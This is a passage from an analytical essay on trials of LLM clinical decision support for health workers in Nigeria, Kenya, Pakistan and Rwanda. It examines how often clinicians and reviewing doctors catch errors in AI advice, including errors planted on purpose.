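The CHEWs reported that the tool had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they reported an AI error in only 0.5%, or about three out of 642. Yet when they left the study, 10 of the 18 who answered the question (56%) agreed that the tool made errors. CHEWs had to write a description of any error they reported during a visit, which may have discouraged them from reporting. A supervisor who relied on those reports to monitor the tool would have seen very few errors.

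### Giving the model the doctor's observations

The model's advice might have been poor because the CHEWs' notes left out important facts. To test this, the researchers built a hybrid note for each patient, combining the medical officer's account of the symptoms and examination with the CHEW's diagnosis and plan. They sent this note to the model with the original instructions. If missing facts were the main problem, the new advice should have been much closer to what the medical officer had decided.

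The model's advice was only a little closer to the doctor's plan. Recommendations about laboratory tests that would have moved the CHEW's plan closer to the doctor's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that would have moved it further away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Recommendations about drugs barely changed. Overall, the model still made about 1.2 recommendations per patient that would have moved the CHEW's plan further from the doctor's, compared with 1.3 before.

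The researchers cannot tell whether the doctors' notes were also incomplete or whether the model produced different conclusions from the same facts. The hybrid notes kept the CHEW's diagnosis, which may have biased the model towards the CHEW's view of the case. Notes with the doctor's observations and no diagnosis would have been a better test of the model's own performance. But the experiment suggests that fuller notes alone would not have made this tool a good substitute for the medical officer.

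### What the medical officers missed

Most of these comparisons treat the medical officer's plan as the right one. There are good reasons to trust her, including the fall in newborn deaths when medical officers joined the clinics in Okeke's experiment. But the extra laboratory tests show that she also missed many cases. The table gives the number of patients who had each condition and how many of them would have been tested for it under each plan.

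| Condition | Patients who had it | Tested under the CHEW's original plan | Tested under the CHEW's revised plan | Tested by the medical officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Urinary infection | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anaemia | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The medical officers ordered the relevant test in only 16 of these 79 cases, three fewer than the CHEWs had without AI. Among patients who turned out not to have the condition, the officers ordered 156 tests, while the CHEWs' original plans included 362, most of them for malaria. The doctors therefore avoided many unnecessary tests but were no better at finding anaemia or urinary infection.

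The doctors did not test 45 patients who had anaemia, all of whom had a reason for testing that was on the research staff's list. They had reported a symptom such as weeks of tiredness, dizziness or difficulty breathing, or they were pregnant or had recently given birth. The study does not show whether the medical officer failed to ask about these things or asked and decided that a test was not worthwhile. Re-examination has the same weakness as the first consultation, because the second clinician also finds only what she asks about, looks for or tests for.

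The misses may be less serious than they appear. Laboratory tests can give false positives, and a doctor may sometimes have treated a patient without ordering a test (the paper reports treatment errors for these conditions only for the CHEWs). The academic doctors, who saw all the test results, found a serious error by the medical officer in only two of their 59 cases. The medical officer also reviewed the extra test results afterwards and flagged any patients who needed follow-up.

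These misses make it harder to judge the AI. If the model recommended an anaemia test that the medical officer had not ordered, the researchers counted the advice as moving away from her plan, even if the patient was anaemic. The tool could therefore, in principle, have been right when it disagreed with the doctor.

The laboratory results suggest that this did not happen often. After the AI's feedback, the CHEWs' plans included 24 more anaemia tests with known results, and only one was positive. Among 24 adults picked at random, two or three would be expected to have anaemia. The feedback also added 14 urine tests with known results, and one was positive. These tests cost about 50 cents each, so a few extra negative results may be acceptable, but there was no sign that the feedback directed tests to the patients who needed them.

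It would also help to know how often two medical officers agree, since no patient in the study saw more than one. Some of the recommendations that led away from the doctor's plan may have matched what another doctor would have done, which could make the model's advice look worse than it was. Disagreement between doctors would not explain why the medical officers saw so little improvement in the revised plans, because they could have approved a plan that differed from their own.

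### Private clinics in the dry season

The Kano clinics are better equipped than many places where CHEWs work. Their CHEWs are better trained than average, according to Abaluck's slides, and those at the community clinic can reach a doctor by telemedicine at any time. The patients were also unusual. Only 6% were under five, so the study provides little evidence about the sick young children who make up much of a community health worker's caseload. In 77% of visits, the CHEW would normally have referred the patient to a doctor.

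The study ran in the dry season, and only 2.6% of patients tested positive for malaria. The AI's feedback led the CHEWs to drop a net 22 malaria tests for people who did not have the disease, which looks sensible. The same advice would be riskier in the rainy season, when more of the dropped tests would have been positive.

The CHEWs also knew that a doctor would see every patient and that nobody would act on the plans they wrote. They had no patients pressing them for a particular drug and no clinic income to think about. The researchers suspect this is partly why most of the CHEWs' plans made treatment depend on a positive test. Ordinary practice may involve more unnecessary treatment, so an AI tool may be able to prevent more of it there.

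The tool was a small model, now two years old, that commented once on a finished note. A newer model that prompted the CHEW with questions during the consultation might do better. In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that LLM support for frontline health workers is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. This conclusion is fair for a tool that comments on notes, but it may not hold for one that helps gather the information.

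The January 2026 paper leaves out two analyses that Abaluck's team originally planned and that are relevant to designing supervision. The first was how often medical officers changed their own plans after reading the CHEWs' notes and the extra test results, which would have shown whether a review can correct the doctor as well as the CHEW. The second was whether the AI improved the CHEWs' decisions about whom to refer. At a health post without a doctor, those decisions determine whether a patient sees a medical officer.

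## Kenya: better notes and unchanged patient outcomes with AI Consult

In Kano, nobody acted on the CHEWs' plans, so the study could not show whether AI changed any patient's health. Researchers in Kenya have followed patients after AI-assisted treatment at Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. An LLM tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' notes there during the visit. Doctors who read the notes found clear improvements, but patients' outcomes did not measurably improve.

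Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have more training than most community health workers and practise more independently. Their clinics also have a laboratory and a pharmacy.

### How AI Consult works

The first version, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians mainly used it for difficult cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. A tool used this way cannot catch a mistake when the clinician is confident enough not to consult it.

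In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs in the background. The five key parts of the record are the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. Each time the clinician finishes one and moves on, the software sends everything she has entered so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before she continues. Whatever the colour, she decides whether to change her plan, and no doctor has to approve her decision.

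At first, Penda ran the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

An alert can lead a clinician to re-examine a patient. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert recommended checking his heart because it was beating fast. She listened to it, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

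That alert depended on a heart rate in the record. Penda set the tool to raise a red alert when vital signs were missing, but made it less strict about gaps in the patient's history because early versions raised too many alerts about them. The tool would probably flag a missing breathing rate for the feverish boy, but it would be less likely to flag that nobody had asked about convulsions.

### Fewer errors in the records

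Penda and OpenAI studied the new version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave it to about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, though the two groups in its table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that the study involved an AI tool.

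In the main study period, from March onwards, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without AI Consult and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. The panel of doctors judged what counted as an error, but when two of them rated the same record, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained one, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29.

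Errors in history-taking fell the most, by 32%. Clinicians with AI also wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 in the other group. Some probably asked more questions, while others may only have written down answers they would have obtained anyway. Someone reading the notes cannot tell which happened, so the study may overstate how much the care itself improved.

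AI Consult had less effect at first. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red alert still unresolved. It could measure this in both groups because the software also ran silently for clinicians who did not see the alerts. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed each one how her rate compared with her colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI and stayed at about 40% among the others.

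Treatment errors had fallen by only 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant. Engineers also made the alerts faster and more reliable during that month, so the later improvement may not have been due to coaching alone.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached about 39% of them. Of those whose clinician had AI, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not significant, and Korom and colleagues treat it as exploratory because so many patients did not respond.

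### The trial of patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a randomised trial (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Nature Medicine, 2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Of the 103 clinical officers, 52 had AI Consult and 51 used the same record system without it.

Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided whether treatment had failed. A failure could be a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or a death.

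Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours AI, so the adjusted result points towards fewer failures with AI, even though the AI group had slightly more before adjustment.

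This can happen when the two groups are spread differently across clinics. In the invented example below, patients with AI do better at both clinics but worse overall, because most of them attend the clinic where failures are more common.

| Treatment failures in an invented example | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 300 (0.7%) | 7 of 700 (1.0%) |
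| Both clinics | 32 of 1,300 (2.5%) | 23 of 1,100 (2.1%) |

The real trial had a similar imbalance because the researchers randomised clinical officers, not individual patients. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the group without AI, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied more of the AI group, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Differences between individual officers may also have affected the comparison.

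The adjusted figure is the better estimate and corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. It is too imprecise to establish a benefit, because the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but they provide less support than separately calculated estimates would, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

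Public accounts of the trial differ because they use different figures. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which comes from the adjusted odds ratio. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw failure rates, which were slightly higher with AI. Both say the difference was not statistically significant.

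### Why a modest benefit is hard to detect

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Few changes to primary care could be expected to do that much. With about 4,700 patients in each group, a 2% failure rate means about 94 failures. If AI prevented a quarter of them, the AI group would have about 24 fewer failures than the other group. The difference would have to be about 30 to be statistically significant, according to a rough calculation that uses the trial's own allowance for patients who share a clinician.

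Agweyu and colleagues write that failures were rarer than they had anticipated, but the 2% rate they found without AI matched the rate assumed in their plan. Instead, they had expected too large a benefit. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial and chief AI officer at PATH, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the group without it in the main comparison. The researchers judged none of the serious events to be related to the tool. But a trial of this size could easily miss a rare harm, so it does not establish that AI-assisted care is as safe as ordinary care.

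### Why better notes may not help patients

The same six physicians rated the notes from 2,000 of the trial's visits. With AI, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Several things could have kept this clear improvement in the notes from changing patient outcomes.

Many of the patients would have recovered anyway, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's account. A better diagnosis changes little about how a child with a cold feels two weeks later. Other benefits take longer to appear than the 14-day follow-up allowed. Treatment for high blood pressure, for example, may prevent a stroke years later.

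The notes may also have improved more than the care. Clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, which might improve the written treatment plan without changing what the patient received. The researchers found little change in the specific decisions they measured. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, antibiotic use was correct for 42% with AI and 46% without. Among adults newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment with AI and 24% without. In young children who met the criteria for a malnutrition check, clinicians diagnosed acute malnutrition in 38% with AI and 36% without. None of these differences was significant, and some of the groups were small, but the results do not show the clear improvement that the physicians saw in the notes.

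Clinicians with AI spent slightly less on antibiotics, by about 15 US cents per patient after adjustment, while the LLM cost about four cents. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it leaves out the other costs of running the system.

Patients' reports are also an imperfect measure of good care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Some patients may be happier with an antibiotic they do not need. If a tool led clinicians to refuse more requests for unnecessary antibiotics, it could improve care and still lead more patients to go to another clinic.

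These explanations, like the Kano results from Abaluck and colleagues, are a reason not to treat better-rated notes as evidence of healthier patients. They do not show that the tool helped patients in ways the trial missed.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The physicians judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

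That share is much larger than the share of alerts the clinicians ignored. The numbers in the trial's flow diagram explain why.

| Clinician's response | Safe and appropriate advice | Neutral advice | Unsafe or inappropriate advice | Decisions judged justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 6 | 9 | 180 of 195 |
| Followed partly | 532 | 25 | 16 | 86 of 573 |
| Ignored | 206 | 9 | 17 | 18 of 232 |

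Most of the decisions that the physicians judged unjustified came from clinicians who had followed part of the advice. The physicians apparently thought these clinicians should usually have followed all of it.

This may be too strict. The clinicians had met the patients and sometimes had good reasons to disregard an alert. In the 2025 study's survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for injected medicines even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Still, the physicians accepted only 18 of the 232 decisions to ignore the advice, and unrecorded reasons seem unlikely to explain most of the rest.

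Ignoring a correct alert can be dangerous. Korom and colleagues describe an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died early in their study. The tool had raised several red alerts that recommended rechecking the infant's breathing and giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the tool did not yet display alerts reliably.

To serve as a safeguard, clinicians also have to reject bad advice. They ignored 17 of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts and followed the other 25 at least partly. They ignored bad advice more often than good advice (40% against 22%), but they fully followed about a fifth of each.

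These are small numbers, but a study of the first version of the tool found something similar. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which the clinician had asked for detailed advice and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. Clinicians ignored the recommendations in 48 of these visits (42%), followed them fully in 25 and partly in 42. Those who partly followed bad advice may have left out the dangerous part. Follow-up reviews found no resulting harm to patients.

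In both studies, clinicians did not follow about four in ten pieces of bad advice. AI Consult seems to have been fairly safe mainly because its advice was usually sound, and much less because clinicians caught its mistakes. Experiments that deliberately give doctors wrong advice test more directly whether they catch mistakes.

In the review of the first version, the model also sometimes contradicted the clinician's note. It described one patient as having no signs of dehydration when the note did not mention hydration. If a clinician copied that into the record, it would be another unchecked "no" that a later reader would have no reason to question.

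The review of red alerts also could not show what the tool had missed. In the 2025 study, doctors found diagnostic errors in 21% of visits where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was green, and treatment errors in 34% of visits where its final rating of the treatment was green. The rates were 46% and 68% after red ratings, so a supervisor could use the colours to decide which records to read first, but not to justify ignoring the green ones.

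### How Penda and the researchers see the results

Penda mainly treats ignored alerts as an uptake problem. Robert Korom, its chief medical officer, told iAfrica that the tool "doesn't dictate decisions" but acts as a safety net. When clinicians ignored alerts, his team coached them and tracked how many they left in red. This makes sense when over 90% of red alerts are sound. But a clinician's rate gets worse when she correctly overrules a bad alert, and improves if she changes the record just to clear an alert. I would want a doctor to review a sample of overruled alerts and give clinicians credit when they were right.

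The researchers who reviewed the first version were more worried about clinicians adopting harmful advice, and called for local safeguards and an easier-to-use tool. Mateen, who worked on both that review and the trial, described the trial's results as "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's account. He sees the tool as safe and useful for clinical decisions, and is working to introduce it in other countries. "Reassuring" is fair because the trial found no obvious harm, but the trial does not yet give a health ministry evidence that patients will benefit.

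Several of the people involved have a stake in the tool. OpenAI paid for the 2025 study and helped analyse it. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI supplied computing credits and technical advice for the trial but had no role in its design or analysis. Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, who worked on both studies, hold stock options in Penda.

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult might help more in clinics with lower standards, because Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them regular feedback. Those clinics would have more errors to correct, but they would also have fewer people to do the coaching and monitoring that Penda used to get its clinicians to act on the alerts.

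## Experiments that test whether doctors notice errors in AI output

The physicians who reviewed Penda's alerts had to judge which advice was bad, and doctors often disagree about that. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting known mistakes in some of an AI's output and mixing it with sound output. They then count how many of the mistakes the reviewing doctor misses.

The doctors in these experiments were in the United States or Pakistan. They worked on written cases that included the facts they needed about each patient, and they had no patients waiting. A medical officer who reviews a community health worker's visits usually has less time and less complete records, so she will probably catch fewer errors.

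### Faulty replies to patients' messages

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer messages that American patients send through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies. They gave 18 patient messages with drafted replies to 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. The doctors could edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained a significant error.

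PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that the average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four drafts. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least one in five edited it but left the error in. A count of edits would therefore have overstated how well the doctors were checking.

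The errors required different checks. A doctor could see a misspelt medicine name in the draft itself, but had to know the current guidance to spot out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination. To catch the remaining errors, the doctor had to compare the draft with the patient's message. One draft missed a patient's urgent signs of a possible blood clot. Another gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message describing a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and only five doctors caught that error.

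At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed even the misspelt medicine, so errors visible on the page may not be much easier to catch than errors that require outside knowledge. The study is too small to rank the errors by difficulty, because with 20 doctors a miss rate of 65% is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. A doctor could have found all four errors without seeing or phoning the patient, unlike the feverish boy's convulsions.

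After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Like the CHEWs in Kano, these doctors were bad at noticing the tool's mistakes.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their replies without AI. Some doctors in such a group might also have mistaken the diabetic emergency for a stomach bug. The results therefore show how badly the review worked, but not how much of the problem the AI caused.

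Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors' attention may have lapsed because most of the drafts were fine. If so, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the tools improve. A better tool could still let fewer errors reach patients. Suppose one tool makes ten errors in 100 drafts and the doctor catches six, while a better tool makes two and the doctor catches neither. Four errors reach patients with the first tool and two with the second. Still, a health programme should not assume that reviewers who did well during a pilot with frequent errors will do equally well when errors are rarer.

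In ordinary use, clinicians seem to edit AI drafts much more often. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always had to edit them. Many felt that the drafts reduced their workload, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

A newer analysis suggests why doctors make some of those edits. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a comparison of AI-generated replies with doctors' real ones across 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the AI's drafts often missed clinical context. A medical officer who has never met the family usually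 cannot supply that context, whereas a family doctor often can because she knows the patient.

### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025, that tested whether wrong AI advice changes doctors' diagnoses. The 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

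All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Most community health workers receive far less training of this kind. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who had received only sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those who had received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases for doctors given only sound advice and 76.1% for those given some wrong advice.

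These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because three of the second group's six recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, and all six cases were about equally hard, the second group would have been right in only about 62% of the cases with wrong recommendations. That would be a fall of nearly 30 points, even though many of the doctors had not consulted the model.

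The trial compared wrong advice with correct advice and had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from losing the help of a good recommendation and how much from being misled by a bad one. Only the second is automation bias in the strict sense. The trial is still discouraging for a health programme that depends on doctors to catch bad advice, because trained doctors who had more than 12 minutes per case and were free to ignore the AI often failed to make up for its mistakes.

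Working conditions could make this worse. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists time pressure, fatigue at the end of long shifts and financial incentives for speed. The trial did not test how much each matters, but they are common in busy clinics.

### Warning doctors about doubtful advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a remedy, with almost the same design. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other was also told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers calculated each accuracy rating by averaging the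 ratings of three language models from different families.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be large or very small. They received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial cannot show which helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have mattered, because it marked which cases to look at again.

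The traffic light also means that the doctor looks for errors with the aid of other AI models, which have already flagged the doubtful cases. This helps when one model makes a mistake that others can recognise from the same text, as they may often do with errors that researchers have planted. It would help much less if the record itself were wrong, as the feverish boy's was.

A green rating may also make doctors less careful, and green ratings at Penda did not rule out errors. Anyone who introduces traffic-light ratings should therefore check how many errors doctors miss under green, as well as how many more they catch under red.

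Another common proposal is for people to form their own view before they see the AI's advice. The CHEWs in Kano had to write a plan before the model commented on it, but they were still poor judges of its advice. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the order may have helped a little. A medical officer might do better because she knows more medicine. But she would have to read the underlying record or transcript before the AI's summary, which would take up some of the time the summary was meant to save.

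### An AI takes the history and a doctor reviews it later

Google tested an arrangement closer to the remote supervision of community health workers. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), an AI system called g-AMIE interviewed patients by text chat, and a doctor reviewed the case afterwards. This is called "asynchronous oversight" because the doctor does not have to be present during the interview.

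The system first collected the patient's history, then asked further questions to choose between possible diagnoses. Before finishing, it summarised what it had learned and asked the patient to confirm the summary. It was not allowed to give the patient a diagnosis or a treatment plan, and a second AI program checked every reply for such advice. After the conversation, the system wrote a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. The reviewing doctor saw both beside the full transcript. She could edit the note and the message, and either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

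Patient actors played out each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE, which they were not used to. Twenty doctors with more experience reviewed the results without knowing whether a person or the AI had done the interview, and a separate panel of doctors rated the quality of the work.

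| | AI | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning-sign questions covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Rate of invented or misremembered details | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Patient message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Reviewing doctor's edits improved the diagnoses | 7% | 20% | 17% |

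The reviewing doctors thought about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically important edit. They most often changed the plan, for example by adding an important test or sending the patient to a higher level of care. They also shortened the AI's long notes, often by removing its reasons for the diagnoses.

The doctors' edits improved the AI's list of diagnoses in about four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in about 13. The edits tended to make its choice of tests worse but improved its advice on follow-up. The independent raters judged the doctors' edits to the AI's message to the patient inappropriate in 43% of cases.

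This may partly reflect disagreement about what makes a good note. The reviewing doctors sometimes edited with billing or later care in mind, and the raters may have had other priorities. Vedadi and colleagues also point out that a very good draft has more room to get worse than better. Even so, the results give little reason to assume that a doctor's edits improve an AI-drafted plan.

The doctors were better at correcting invented details, which Vedadi and colleagues found they did consistently. They could compare the note with the transcript, so they could recognise statements the patient had never made. Some of these mistakes mattered. In one case, the AI overlooked pain in the upper right of the abdomen, then cited the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. A doctor with only the note would have found the argument reasonable. Community health programmes that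 use AI to write up visits could give supervisors the same advantage by keeping a recording or transcript, with the family's permission.

A transcript cannot give the reviewing doctor answers to questions that nobody asked. The AI left out more than a third of the warning-sign questions on the examiners' list, though not all of these omissions were errors, because a good clinician would not ask every question on such a list. When an omission did matter, the doctor could not send the patient a quick question. She had to approve the message or ask for a new consultation, and in interviews the doctors complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient. A supervisor who can phone the family has an advantage over these doctors.

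Reviewing a case took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. The difference may be smaller for an ordinary clinic visit, because typed consultations are probably slower than spoken ones. Faster reviews would help a busy clinic, but one doctor still could not check every household visit in an Indian sector. The doctors found the reviewing tiring, and the AI's notes took slightly longer to check than the human interviewers' notes.

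Patient actors make such experiments possible, because every interviewer can meet the same "patient" and the researchers know the right diagnosis. But actors work from a prepared account of the illness, so they are less likely than a real mother to leave out an important symptom. In this study, the actors also reported any physical findings themselves, so nobody could miscount a breathing rate or misread a thermometer. And since nobody was ill, the study could not show whether a patient would have understood the message, followed the advice or recovered. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs its authors.

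### Whether a doctor improves on the AI alone

A meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI in many fields. People with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Such losses were also more common when people made decisions, such as diagnoses, than when they created something.

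A competent reviewer can make results worse. Suppose an AI gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a doctor corrects three of the wrong answers. If she also changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones, she spoils four or five, and patients would have been slightly better off, on average, without her review. As the AI improves, a larger share of her changes will fall on answers that were already right, unless she can tell which ones to leave alone.

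Averages can mislead because some errors are much more serious than others. A doctor who catches one missed diabetic emergency and makes four unnecessary but harmless changes has probably helped her patients. The Google study had only 60 scenarios, far too few to measure how well reviewers catch rare and dangerous mistakes.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 50 doctors in family, internal or emergency medicine either conventional resources plus an LLM or conventional resources alone. The LLM did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning or save them significant time. On its own, the LLM scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with only conventional resources, although the confidence interval ran from 2 to 30 points.

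This may be because the doctors did not know how to prompt the model well, and training may help. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a talk on four studies of doctors and language models, describes significant gains in diagnostic accuracy but also warns that doctors remain vulnerable when the model is wrong. Both effects may well occur because doctors accept more of the model's advice, which improves their results when it is right and worsens them when it is wrong, even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad.

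The comparison with AI alone also depends on who gathered the facts. Goh and colleagues gave the doctors and the model written cases, so the doctors could not notice that a child looked ill. In a village, somebody has to count the breaths and feel for a stiff neck before a model can advise. A doctor who only reads the resulting record is doing the task AI does best, while a doctor who examines the patient has information the AI lacks. The meta-analysis implies that a person is most likely to add something in the second situation.

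### Rwanda: good answers to well-prepared questions

If a model writes better answers than the clinician who checks them, the clinician may not improve them much. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' and models' answers to questions from 101 Rwandan community health workers. The workers described typical patients in voice recordings and asked for advice. Fourteen general practitioners, six senior nurses and five language models answered the questions. Six senior doctors then rated a random sample of the answers on 11 measures, including accuracy, omissions, possible harm and understanding of local conditions.

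All five models scored higher on average than the local clinicians. Gemini-2, a Google model, beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points on a five-point scale. When the models worked in Kinyarwanda, the main local language, their scores fell by only about 0.15 points, and they still did better than the clinicians. (One model, Meditron-70B, produced unusable answers in Kinyarwanda, so the researchers left it out of that comparison.)

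The clinicians' short answers did well on avoiding irrelevant material but poorly on including everything important, and Rutunda and colleagues think the raters preferred the models' longer, more structured answers. Some of the missing advice may have mattered to a patient. But a doctor on the phone can start with a brief answer and add to it when the worker asks, so one written reply probably understates how much they could help.

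A more serious objection is that the ratings test knowledge of medicine but not knowledge of the patient. The raters saw the same description as the models and the clinicians, and nobody could ask the worker a question or examine the child. If the worker had left out an important symptom, the raters could reasonably have given a high score to advice that was wrong for the patient.

The study also started with unusually good case descriptions. The workers attended a one-day workshop on presenting a case, where they were told to include essential details such as age and sex and to record in a quiet place. Nurses then rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions, about one in five, because the recording was inaudible, the worker had not followed the required format, or the question left out information a clinician would need. The nurses did not note which reason applied. In a working service, a supervisor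 would have to deal with those questions too, and they might be the ones where a conversation with the worker matters most.

Before anyone answered the questions, language experts corrected the transcripts and translations, listening to the original recording where necessary. They left 586 of 2,784 translations (21%) from the first translation tool unchanged, and about 96% of those from GPT-4o, which replaced it. GPT-4o was probably much more accurate, but its fluent translations may also have given the experts less reason to look for errors. The study included no planted errors to test this. In a service without such experts, any transcription or translation errors would reach the model.

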